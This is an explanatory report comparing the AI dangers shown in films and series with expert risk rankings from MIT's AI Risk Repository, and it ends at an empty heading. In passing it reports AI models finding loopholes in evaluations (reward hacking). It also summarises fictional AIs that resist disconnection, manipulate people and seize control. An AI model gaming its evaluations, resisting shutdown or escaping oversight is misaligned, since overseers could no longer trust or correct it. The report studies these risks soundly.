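# Which AI risks popular fiction overrepresents and which it leaves out

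## How can stories about AI be compared with risks from AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) appeared in stories long before engineers could build it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre that studied AI stories with the Royal Society, traces the idea from the golden servants of the Greek god Hephaestus to the *Roboti* of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Real systems therefore arrive "pre-loaded with meaning", as the centre puts it, and the way people talk about them can influence how governments regulate them. Researchers and public bodies have also compiled lists of possible harms from AI, mostly since 2020, sometimes with an estimate of how likely or how bad each one is. Some risks appear in both films and these lists, and researchers can measure the overlap by counting once they have decided what to count.

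Counting the dangers in stories can show which ones audiences meet repeatedly and which they rarely meet. It does not assume that screenwriters mean to predict anything. As Hermann points out in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021), science fiction tells dramas for a human audience and is not a form of technology assessment. Even an excellent film can therefore be a poor guide to risk.

### Popular fiction and narrative templates

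Popular AI fiction here means films and series with large audiences in which an AI system matters to the plot. Baker discusses typical examples in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*: *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *Ex Machina* and *Minority Report*. *Minority Report* is a borderline case, because its crime predictions come from three psychic humans and viewers have to supply the analogy with software themselves. Books count only if they originated a plot that people know without having read the book, as Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* did with the creation that turns on its maker. Including all books would make the comparison useless, because there is so much written science fiction that a patient reader could probably find a novel about any risk, and a novel with two thousand readers is little evidence of how the public imagines AI.

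Some of these plots serve as narrative templates, widely known stories whose roles and turning points people can invoke by naming a title. Someone who mentions *The Terminator* in an argument about military AI brings in a defence network that becomes self-aware, a war against humanity and a small band of resisters without having to describe them. Futures Garden's *AI and science fiction* reports that 76% of Germans aged 16 and over named the Terminator when the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked which AI machines they knew from films, books or comics. The survey measured recognition, and it is harder to test whether people also reason with the plot.

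### Risks and their causes

A risk is a possible harm with a probability and a severity. The European Union's AI Act defines it this way (European Commission, *Article 3*). *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) defines risk more loosely, as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain the repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents into 24 kinds. The looser definition covers any harm that somebody has described, whereas the legal one also requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be.

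A risk estimate combines how bad an event would be with how likely it is. A film can show how bad a disaster would be, but it doesn't show viewers how likely it is, because the disaster happens in the story whether its real odds are one in a thousand or close to certain.

Risks also differ in how they come about. Misuse is when people use AI to do harm, such as when a fraudster fakes a relative's voice to extract money. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. A mild version already turns up in testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that AI models now more often find loopholes in the evaluations meant to measure them. This is an example of what researchers call specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal objective it was given but defeats the purpose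 behind it.

Some harms are neither misuse nor accidents, because nobody commits them and no machine malfunctions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed examining these from a structural perspective, which means studying how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war. Similarly, when software becomes cheaper than staff, each employer makes a sensible decision to replace workers, but together those decisions may leave many people without work.

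Two structural harms will be important later in this report. Gradual disempowerment means people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any revolt. Coordination failure happens when parties who each act reasonably, given what the others do, produce an outcome that is bad for everyone.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural harms from others by asking whether the danger would go away if one person behaved differently. Stopping a fraudster stops the fraud, but persuading one employer to keep its staff barely changes the labour market. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

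Real events do not always fit a single category of risk. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, which would have made the crash a purely technical accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the whole unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to argue that better engineering alone would not have removed the danger. A screenwriter could show these pressures by starting the story a few months before the crash.

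Comparing a film with real risks therefore requires separating the danger from its cause. Slattery and colleagues classify every risk twice, once by the harm and once by how it arises. The second classification records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether on purpose, and whether before or after the system goes into use. In the *Terminator* films, for example, a defence network becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war by launching the missiles itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI could lead to nuclear war without taking part in the fighting, just by getting better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles. States might then fear that they could not strike back after an attack, so in a crisis even a defensively minded government would feel pressure to strike first.

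A film can show a danger that experts fear but give it a cause that they reject. Comparing only the dangers would count that film as a match. Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues catalogued from the research literature, 42% arise from AI systems and 38% from human decisions, while intended and unintended harms make up 35% each. Films in which the machine always causes harm on purpose would therefore misrepresent the causes, even if every danger they showed were one that experts fear.

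### A ratio for overrepresentation

A risk is overrepresented when its share of attention in fiction exceeds its share of concern by some stated measure. Dividing the first share by the second gives a ratio that is above 1 for overrepresented risks and below 1 for underrepresented ones.

Suppose a danger appears in 60 of 100 films, and a panel of experts with 100 points of concern to distribute gives it 10. The ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6. Weighting the films by ticket sales can change that ratio. If the 60 films are mostly minor releases that sold 30% of all tickets, it drops to 3. If they include the blockbusters and sold 90%, it rises to 9. The experts' scores can change the ratio just as much. If they had given the danger 40 points, the unweighted ratio would be 1.5, which would show little overrepresentation. The table lists these invented cases.

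| Share of fiction | Ratio if experts give 10 points | Ratio if experts give 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 films | 6 | 1.5 |
| 30% of tickets sold | 3 | 0.75 |
| 90% of tickets sold | 9 | 2.25 |

With 30% of tickets and 40 points, the danger that looked six times too prominent is now underrepresented, even though the films are the same. A ratio is therefore close to meaningless unless its counting rule is stated.

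The experts' points add up to 100, but the percentages of films that show each danger can add up to far more, because films often contain several dangers at once. It is therefore fairer to compare the points with each danger's share of all depictions. Suppose 60 of 100 films show a danger to which the experts gave 10 points. If the films contain 200 depictions of danger in total, those 60 make up 30% of them, and the ratio is 3 rather than 6.

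Researchers have already used this kind of measure on the news. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares 15 causes of death in the United States with their coverage in three large news outlets during 2023. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. The terrorism ratio is so large because terrorism killed only 16 people in the United States that year. The ratio will also be very large for any AI risk that the benchmark puts near zero.

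In the methods document for *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, Acisu (2025) reran the news study's count under different rules. Requiring an article to mention a cause of death more than once often removed half the articles or more. It reduced the share of COVID-19 the most, since many articles mentioned the pandemic only in passing. A wider set of over 200 outlets gave similar results. Anyone counting films must likewise decide whether to include one in which a spaceship computer misbehaves for a single scene. The researchers at Our World in Data don't think coverage should match deaths exactly, and they remark that a newspaper that did this would be boring and soon go out of business. Films need not match risks exactly either, so a high ratio describes what audiences see without showing whether anyone should have made different films.

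### Yardsticks that disagree

Deaths are a useful denominator because officials count them. An AI catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to count, so the comparison has to use another measure of concern: expert ratings of severity, how often a risk appears in the research literature, or harms already observed.

The main source of expert ratings is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts on the repository's 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing those of others. Such ratings are better suited to ranking risks than to working out what share of films each one deserves. The five highest risks all average between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic, for instance more than a million deaths), and these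 differences are far too small to show that one of the five deserves more films than another. The ranking also depends on how the question is worded. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 20th by severity, but 8th when the experts each picked the three risks that most concerned them. Part of the reason may be that they rated severity only within their own fields but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

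The repository allows a comparison between fiction and the research literature because it records how many documents mention each risk. Slattery and colleagues state that these counts do not measure likelihood or severity. The counts reflect what researchers have written about so far, so a favourite subject of fiction may have little literature to compare it with. For example, the treatment of possibly sentient machines, which is central to *Blade Runner*, appears in 3% of the documents. The Delphi study does not help with this risk either, because its severity scale did not cover harm to an AI system and the results for that risk confused the experts who had provided the ratings.

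Observed harm seems the most solid of the three measures, but it probably undercounts some risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts reported incidents into the same 24 kinds. Most of the recent incidents involving malicious actors are frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and systems that generate video, voice or images account for around half of all reports, according to the initiative's figures. The socioeconomic and environmental category has never had more than three incidents in a year, although over 75% of the documents in the literature discuss it. The Delphi experts also placed two of its risks among their top five: competitive dynamics, in which AI developers or states race each other at the expense of safety, and power centralization, in which AI concentrates wealth and control in few hands. The likeliest explanation for the low count is that the database records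 specific events, while a race between companies has no date, location or single victim who might file a report.

The incident data are also an imperfect benchmark for fiction because they may share some of its bias towards dramatic events. They come from the AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, describes as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, and the figures on causes of death suggest that newsrooms heavily favour dramatic events. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, voluntary reporting skews the sample of 1,600 incidents, and the patterns are only indicative. Reviewers can also disagree about the same reports. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the severity of the same ten incidents and reached an agreement score of 0.31,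 where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Without careful instructions, people who code the dangers in films are unlikely to agree more closely.

Measures of AI risk differ most for the largest disasters. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) counts misuse, damage to information and failures of critical systems among the harms that have already occurred, and says the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks are insufficiently understood. An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people against their will, has never occurred, so any film about one overrepresents the risk compared with observed harm, though it may not compared with expert ratings of severity.

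### What a gap can mean

Underrepresentation is also ambiguous. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) drew on accounts from leading scholars and concluded that many stories and storytellers are missing. But "missing" can describe quite different situations, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

There may be no story about a given risk. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) comes close to such a claim when it points to a lack of portrayals of machine learning, the technique by which current AI systems pick up patterns from data, in roughly the last decade of science fiction. A single counterexample would disprove a claim that no story exists.

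More often, a story about a risk exists but few people know it. In *Strong and weak AI narratives*, Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024) separate "strong" stories, about humanlike or superhuman AI, from "weak" ones, about how existing AI systems work and what they do. They argue that strong narratives dominate science fiction, but they name exceptions, including Steven Soderbergh's *Kimi* (2022), a thriller about voice assistants and surveillance. *Kimi* doesn't provide a template for discussing that danger, because a speaker who mentioned it in a debate would probably have to explain the plot. *Black Mirror*, another of their exceptions, is well known, but each episode tells a new story, so the title reminds people of a mood more than a plot.

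Sometimes a story is famous, but audiences don't read it as being about AI risk. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which Disney filmed as part of *Fantasia* (1940), an apprentice enchants a broom to carry water, and it keeps going until the place floods. The scene fairly depicts a machine that carries out its user's request in a way that defeats the user's purpose. Millions of people know it, but they would be unlikely to mention the broom if a poll asked them to name AI machines from the movies.

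## Which dangers do AI films and series show?

AI characters in films are villains about half the time, and that share has stayed level for seventy years, according to the largest count, Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*. That is less often than many people assume, and less than the title of DW's *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025) suggests. For the count, a data blogger trained a model to search more than 24,000 film summaries on Wikipedia for AI characters and label each one as friend or foe. AI characters appear in nearly 15% of this decade's mainstream films.

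The blogger reads this as a 50% chance that a film's AI will seek to annihilate humanity. That overstates the result, because a gangster's robot bodyguard is also a villain but isn't trying to wipe out humanity. A single label also fits some films badly, such as *Terminator 2*, which has both a heroic machine and an evil one. The blogger doesn't report checking the model's labels against a human reader's, so its error rate is unknown. Smaller studies, in which researchers examined each story more closely, give a better idea of what the danger is.

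### What researchers have counted

Hammele's doctoral thesis at the University of Passau, *Künstliche Intelligenz im Film*, sorts 71 feature films from 1970 to 2020 by plot structure. She used narrative theories about characters' roles and the boundaries they cross to identify three basic stories: AI threatens people, AI frees itself from people, or AI and people try to live with each other. Kurpicz-Briki's breakdown of the results in *Threat, liberation and relationship* adds up to 70 films rather than 71.

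AI is a threat in 29 of the 70 films (41%). It threatens society as a whole in only 15 of these (21% of all the films) and individuals in the other 14. In another 21 films, people are the danger, and an AI tries to escape humans who want to imprison, reprogram or destroy it. The remaining 20 are about relationships. The 13 romances and three parent-child stories all end in failure, while in the four friendships the human first rejects the AI and then warms to it on a shared mission.

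Hammele selected Western productions set in a near future on Earth and excluded cyborgs and robots from other planets, which leaves out some very popular films, including *Star Wars*, *RoboCop* and *Transformers*. She also found that AI in the films she studied almost always stands for something else. In ten of the liberation stories, the AI resembles a child or teenager, and a film about a robot child who runs away may be more about parents than robots. Counting it as a depiction of AI risk is an interpretation that its audience might not share.

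For *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) searched the film database IMDb for robots and AI, found 113 films and collected 565 pages of plot synopses. A program called Alceste divided the text into 3,957 short passages and sorted 73% of them into six classes by shared vocabulary. The researchers then read the typical words in each class and gave it a name.

| Class | Share of classified text | Some typical words | Some typical films |
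|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27% | fire, shoot, gun, run | *Terminator* series, *RoboCop* |
| Support | 22% | ship, rebel, battle, escape | *Star Wars* series |
| Relationship | 17% | human, created, artificial, scientist | *Blade Runner*, *Morgan* |
| Production | 14% | enigma, coop, must, need | *Interstellar*, *The Imitation Game* |
| Rule | 12% | matrix, phone, answer, told | *The Matrix* trilogy, *Eagle Eye* |
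| Institution | 8% | computer, soviet, president, military | *Colossus*, *WarGames* |

These are shares of text, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more than one with a short synopsis. The method also captures the action in a scene better than the danger behind it. "Gun", "door" and "run" would describe a chase whether the killer was a machine or a human. "Enigma" and "coop" presumably come from the German cipher machine in *The Imitation Game* and from Cooper, the hero of *Interstellar*, which suggests that two plots largely shaped one of the six classes. The sample includes *Edward Scissorhands* and *The Imitation Game*, a biography of the mathematician Alan Turing, which shows how loose the search was. The newest films date from 2019.

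Still, Peiro and colleagues found that the vocabulary separates stories about individual machines from stories about systems, a distinction that a friend-or-foe label misses. The two classes in which AI is part of how a state or a whole society is run, "rule" and "institution", together make up 20% of the classified text. The "antagonist" class, with its gunfights, makes up 27%, a smaller lead than the fame of the killer robot would suggest.

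A third study, *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022), classifies 115 fictional AIs, which seven specialists from Japan's association of science fiction writers helped to choose. Two experts scored traits such as consciousness, language ability, human shape and connection to networks, and their agreement score was high, at 0.86. A clustering method then produced four groups: 46 humanlike characters, 26 "buddies" such as the spaceship computer HAL 9000, 25 systems that serve as infrastructure, and 18 simple machines. Every member of the infrastructure group, which includes Skynet from the *Terminator* films, dates from 1970 or later.

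Wright (2022), who summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that humanlike AI was the most common type in the sample. This is little evidence about films, because only seven of the 115 characters first appeared in one and 93 come from novels. Where several AIs had similar characteristics, the specialists also kept the original and dropped the imitations. This makes sense for mapping the variety of ideas in a genre, but it removes the repetition that makes a danger familiar to audiences. The scores are also little evidence of how dangerous the AIs are. The infrastructure group averaged 0.82 out of 1 for friendliness to humans, even though it includes Skynet, and the four groups did not differ significantly on that trait.

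Paula Murphy examined more than 50 films about human-level AI for her book *AI in the Movies*. She writes in The Conversation (2024) that the fear of machines rebelling and taking over has remained remarkably consistent, while its setting has changed from the Cold War and the space race to video games and the internet. The share of villains in Stat Significant's much larger sample also stayed level. But Hammele found that the way machines threaten people changed. They relied mostly on toughness and physical strength from the 1970s to the 1990s, and mostly on cunning, manipulation and networks in the 2010s.

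Unlike these studies, Boyd's *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom* counts how the stories end, covering 157 films. In 81 of them people avert the threat, in 56 there is no AI catastrophe, and in 20 AI destroys humanity or permanently dominates it. The figures are rough. Boyd is a science fiction author who coded the films as an enthusiast. His text also gives the dataset as 61 films, and it defines a category for threats still active at the end that doesn't appear in the results. Some of the labels are debatable. He counts *The Terminator* as a threat averted, although the war with the machines still lies ahead when the film ends.

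Still, the pattern would hold even if many of the films were miscoded. AI threatens catastrophe in 101 of Boyd's films, and people stop it in four out of five of those. The typical AI film therefore shows an enormous danger that people can defeat, usually within days and often by destroying one machine.

### Five recurring dangers

The best-known danger is the killer robot. In *The Terminator* (1984), the AI Skynet sends a robot that looks like a man back from 2029 to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor before she gives birth to the leader of the human resistance. The robot hunts the women of that name listed in the Los Angeles telephone directory. Boyd points out that Skynet is the real threat in this story, but that audiences remember the robot played by Arnold Schwarzenegger.

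Some fictional computers try to rule people rather than kill them. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. At the end, Colossus promises peace in return for obedience, which it can force on everyone.

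Other machines do harm because they misunderstand their task. The military computer in *WarGames* (1983) runs simulations of nuclear war. A teenager connects to it by telephone and starts one, thinking it is an unreleased video game. The computer keeps playing after he hangs up, shows the officers on duty a Soviet attack that isn't happening, and tries to work out the launch codes to finish the game. It isn't hostile, and it stops after it plays noughts and crosses against itself and learns that some games have no winner.

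In some films, the danger comes from an artificial companion in the home. In *M3GAN* (2022), an engineer at a toy company gives her orphaned niece a robot doll and tells it to protect the girl from harm. The doll kills a dog that has bitten the girl and then the dog's owner. Other fictional companions are nonviolent. In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, which turns out to be in love with hundreds of other people as well and eventually leaves them all.

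In a newer kind of story, governments fight to own an AI. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023), an AI called the Entity has infiltrated the world's intelligence and defence networks. Its original source code is in a sunken Russian submarine, in a chamber that opens with a two-part key. Every government, including the one that employs the hero, Ethan Hunt, wants the key so that it can control the Entity. Hunt wants to destroy the Entity.

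Many films combine these dangers. In *I, Robot* (2004), a central computer misjudges its mission, decides to rule and uses violent robots to enforce its decision. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), which sorts real and fictional failures by cause and effect, notes that this computer has the same goal as Colossus. The paper also contends that most shows about AI failure follow *The Terminator*, with a self-aware AI that tries to destroy humanity. It gives no count, and Hammele's figures make the claim doubtful. AI endangers society as a whole in only 15 of her 29 threat films, and an AI can do that without trying to destroy humanity. Colossus, for example, takes charge of people and keeps them alive.

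Most of these plots are about misalignment. People build the machine carelessly or hand it too much power, but misuse is rare.

### What large audiences have seen

All these counts give an obscure horror film the same weight as *Star Wars*. Peiro and colleagues also recorded each film's budget and takings, and they describe their "support" class, mostly *Star Wars* films, as having large budgets and high box-office returns. Weighting the films by ticket sales would therefore probably raise the share of helpful AI. The best-known robots in *Star Wars* fight on the heroes' side, and the main danger is an empire run by people.

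Stat Significant measured a film's influence by counting the links to its page from other Wikipedia pages. Science fiction from the years after the first *Star Wars*, such as *Alien*, *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*, scores well, as do recent franchise films, especially Marvel's. *2001: A Space Odyssey* is the only much older film among them. But the measure favours films that people write about, so a cult film can score well without having sold many tickets.

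The table lists the danger in ten well-known films that have AI at the centre of the plot.

| Film | Danger | Cause in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | A ship's computer kills most of the crew | It puts the mission first, and the astronauts plan to disconnect it |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | A machine hunts the boy who will lead humanity in a coming war | A defence network turned on people when they tried to switch it off |
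| *The Matrix* (1999) | Machines keep people in a simulation and draw energy from their bodies | The machines won a war against humans |
| *I, Robot* (2004) | Robots confine people to their homes | A central computer wants to protect people from themselves |
| *WALL-E* (2008) | A ship's autopilot keeps humanity from returning to Earth | It obeys a centuries-old order from the head of a company |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | A robot manipulates a programmer and leaves him locked in | Her maker holds her captive and she wants to escape |
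| *Big Hero 6* (2014) | A masked man attacks with a swarm of tiny robots | He stole them to avenge his daughter |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | A program tries to exterminate humanity | Its task was to keep the peace, and it sees people as the obstacle |
| *Free Guy* (2021) | A games company tries to delete intelligent characters | Its owner wants to hide that he stole their code |
| *The Wild Robot* (2024) | Armed robots come to seize a robot who has raised a gosling | Her manufacturer wants what she has learned |

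AI is the main source of danger in seven of the ten films. The future of all humanity is at stake in five, a far larger proportion than the 21% of Hammele's films in which AI threatens society. Big productions may well favour bigger disasters, but ten hand-picked titles are not enough to establish this. In the other three films, people are the source of the danger, and in two of those their victims are AI characters. *Big Hero 6* is the only one of the ten in which the main danger is a person using robots against other people, and those robots are a boy's science project.

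Researchers have counted the dangers shown in series much less than those in films. Hammele, Peiro and colleagues, and Stat Significant all covered only films. Students at SWPS University in Poland included series in a report for Wikimedia Europe, but they interpreted selected works rather than counting dangers. The USC Norman Lear Center's *Representations of the Future of Medicine in Scripted Entertainment* counts words used on television. Over one year of Spanish-language broadcasts, it found 179 mentions of ten terms related to the future of medicine, and "inteligencia artificial" was one of the two most frequent. The count doesn't distinguish scenes in which AI saves a patient from scenes in which it kills one.

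The missing counts matter because a series can follow a danger for longer than a film. *Battlestar Galactica* (2003–2009) begins like many films, with robots destroying the worlds of the people who built them, and then spends four seasons with the survivors. *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) starts with a secret government system that watches everyone to predict violence. Over several years, a rival system gains access to the same surveillance and begins to remove people it considers a threat to order. A coder who assigned one danger to each title would have to choose among mass surveillance, misuse by officials and rule by machine.

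### The releases of 2025 and 2026

The most recent films keep the familiar threats but pay more attention to who owns the machine. *Companion*, from January 2025, is a rare story of misuse, in which a robot turns violent as part of a man's plan. He alters the settings of his robot girlfriend, who believes she is human, so that she will kill a rich acquaintance and he can take the money.

*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* followed in May 2025. In it, the Entity takes over one country's nuclear arsenal after another, and the remaining governments have to decide whether to strike before they lose their own weapons. In *M3GAN 2.0*, released that June, a defence contractor uses the doll's stolen design to build a robot soldier, which escapes its control, and the engineer from the first film has to rebuild M3GAN to fight it. In *Tron: Ares*, from October 2025, two technology companies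 compete for a piece of code that would let digital beings survive in the physical world. One company wants to sell these beings as soldiers that the buyer can replace at will. Ares, one of these soldiers, disobeys, while a second program keeps following its orders after the executive who gave them has lost control.

Of the five films, *Mercy*, released in January 2026, is the furthest from a robot war. An AI judge will have a police detective executed unless he shows within 90 minutes that he did not murder his wife. He can search cameras, phones and databases for evidence, and he must bring the calculated probability of his guilt below a set threshold. Boyd calls this "procedural doom", because the threat is a legal process that the accused cannot refuse. Its danger is also the closest of the five to one that an existing institution could create, because it could happen without a conscious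 machine or a rebellion if officials were willing to let software decide.

Boyd sees the AI films of the 2020s as more domestic, corporate and military than their predecessors. The five films fit that description, but most of its elements are old. In *Colossus* (1970), a computer controls nuclear weapons, and in *RoboCop* (1987), a company tries to sell an armed police robot that shoots an executive during a demonstration. Hammele's finding that machines now threaten people through manipulation and networks is better evidence of change because it draws on many more films. The Entity fits this finding well, but M3GAN and the soldiers of *Tron: Ares* still rely mostly on physical force.

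## Which AI risks do experts rank highest?

The experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues judged five of the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository to be the most severe: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. AI pursuing its own goals, the threat in most of the best-known AI films, was not in the top five, although the experts thought it more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe. The ranking depends partly on how the repository divides the risks.

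### Twenty-four risks in seven domains

The repository combines existing lists of AI risks. According to CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, the repository's builders searched academic databases, consulted experts and retrieved more than 17,000 records. Among these they found 43 documents that classify AI risks. They extracted over 700 risks from the documents and, in the first version, from 2024, sorted them into 23 kinds within seven domains. They have since added more documents and a 24th kind, multi-agent risks.

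The average document mentioned only 34% of the 23 kinds of risk in the pooled list, and even the most comprehensive one missed about 30%. Comparing films with a single expert's list could therefore make a risk seem overrepresented in fiction just because the list omitted it.

The table puts all 24 risks in plain words, following the definitions in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

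| Domain | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment of groups; exposure to harmful content; systems that work worse for some groups than for others |
| Privacy and security | Leaking or guessing private information; AI systems that attackers can break into or manipulate |
| Misinformation | False information that AI spreads without anyone intending it; loss of a shared sense of what is true |
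| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and propaganda on a large scale; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and targeted manipulation |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human work and creativity; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
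| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; unreliable systems; systems whose decisions nobody can explain; mistreatment of AI that may be sentient; multi-agent risks |

The entry on weapons and cyberattacks covers people who deliberately use AI as a tool, for example to write malware. The entry on dangerous capabilities covers what AI systems can do, such as deceive people or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from a malicious user, a misaligned system or an accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

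AI takeover has no entry of its own. It fits best under AI pursuing its own goals, whose definition includes systems that seek power, but the machines in a takeover film also need dangerous capabilities to win. Specification gaming also belongs under AI pursuing its own goals, because the definition mentions reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in training without doing what its designers wanted. Gradual disempowerment is closest to loss of human agency, which happens when people hand key decisions to AI and lose the ability to shape their own lives. Coordination failure fits under both competitive dynamics, which covers races between companies or states, and multi-agent risks, which covers AI systems that collude, come into conflict or set off failures in one another.

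### How the panel rated them

The experts answered in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and could read one another's anonymous comments between rounds. Of the 272, 214 completed all three.

For each risk, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked the experts to estimate the likelihood of five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the next five years. The experts divided 100 points among the levels, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks, while under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

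A risk's severity score is the average of the five harm levels, numbered 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), weighted by the points an expert gives each. If an expert gives 4 points to negligible harm, 14 to minor, 32 to substantial, 28 to severe and 22 to catastrophic, the score is 0.04 × 1 + 0.14 × 2 + 0.32 × 3 + 0.28 × 4 + 0.22 × 5 = 3.5, which is close to the panel's scores for the highest risks. An expert who gave half the points to minor harm and half to catastrophic harm would also get 3.5, so experts can expect very different outcomes and still have the same score.

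The table shows the five most severe risks, with AI pursuing its own goals for comparison.

| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations | Panel members with expertise in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
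| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | 71 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | below 3.44 | about 17% | 9% | 125 |

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These estimates don't imply that a catastrophe is almost certain, because Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated. They did not ask how likely it was that at least one of the 18 would cause a catastrophe.

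Severity scores and chances of catastrophe produce different rankings. The experts gave misalignment, in which AI pursues its own goals, a higher chance of catastrophe than false information but a lower average severity score, so they must also have given more weight to its milder outcomes. They were surer that false information would do real damage, and thought misalignment might do little or a great deal. The chance of catastrophe seems the better comparison for films in which humanity's survival is at stake, and by that measure misalignment ranks about level with competitive dynamics.

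The experts expected mitigations to make every risk less severe, but they still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks. Their estimates were 12% each for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm, and 11% each for power centralization and inequality. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by about ten percentage points. One panel member thought that even a little coordination would help a lot, for instance if AI developers founded a mutual insurance company and used it to police each other. The drop may also be large partly because the estimate started high and had more room to fall.

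Loss of human agency and multi-agent risks both scored below the top five, and the panel gave each a 5–10% chance of catastrophe with mitigations. One expert thought multi-agent risks could lead to loss of agency if people lost track of millions of interacting AI agents but depended on them too heavily to switch them off. Another gave loss of agency a 10% chance of catastrophe, or 5% with mitigations, citing gradual disempowerment. A third saw multi-agent systems mainly as a catalyst for other risks.

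AI welfare has no usable rating, and Saeri and colleagues warn against taking its low score to mean that it is unimportant. The experts' comments differed widely. One was more than 99.999% sure that there was nothing to harm, but thought that if that was wrong, the suffering could be many times greater than that of all factory farming. Another worried more about people making bad decisions because they wrongly believe that an AI can suffer.

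The panel also considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but held the developers of general-purpose AI and the governments and regulators overseeing them most responsible for prevention. Saeri and colleagues see a collective-action problem, since a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden itself while everyone shares the benefit.

### What counts as a catastrophe

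The study defines catastrophe much more broadly than the end of the world seen in films. Its scale covers ten kinds of harm, and a risk reaches the top level, catastrophe, if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech told the experts to rate a risk with several possible harms by the highest level any of them reached, so a risk could count as catastrophic without killing anyone.

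The financial threshold is probably the easiest to reach. One panel member pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the damage would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. Another put the cost of AI-assisted scams at over $20 billion a year already, which would add up to $100 billion over the five years. Saeri and colleagues had raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial run, because some harms already exceeded the lower figure every year. This left no level for losses between the two figures, and a panel member asked where to put them.

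The top level also groups very different outcomes together. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They add that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster than a gradual social change. If so, the ratings may understate slow harms such as the loss of human agency.

Under these definitions, an expert who gave misalignment a 17% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of a trading program that wipes out $100 billion rather than anything like *The Terminator*.

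### Other ways of ranking the risks

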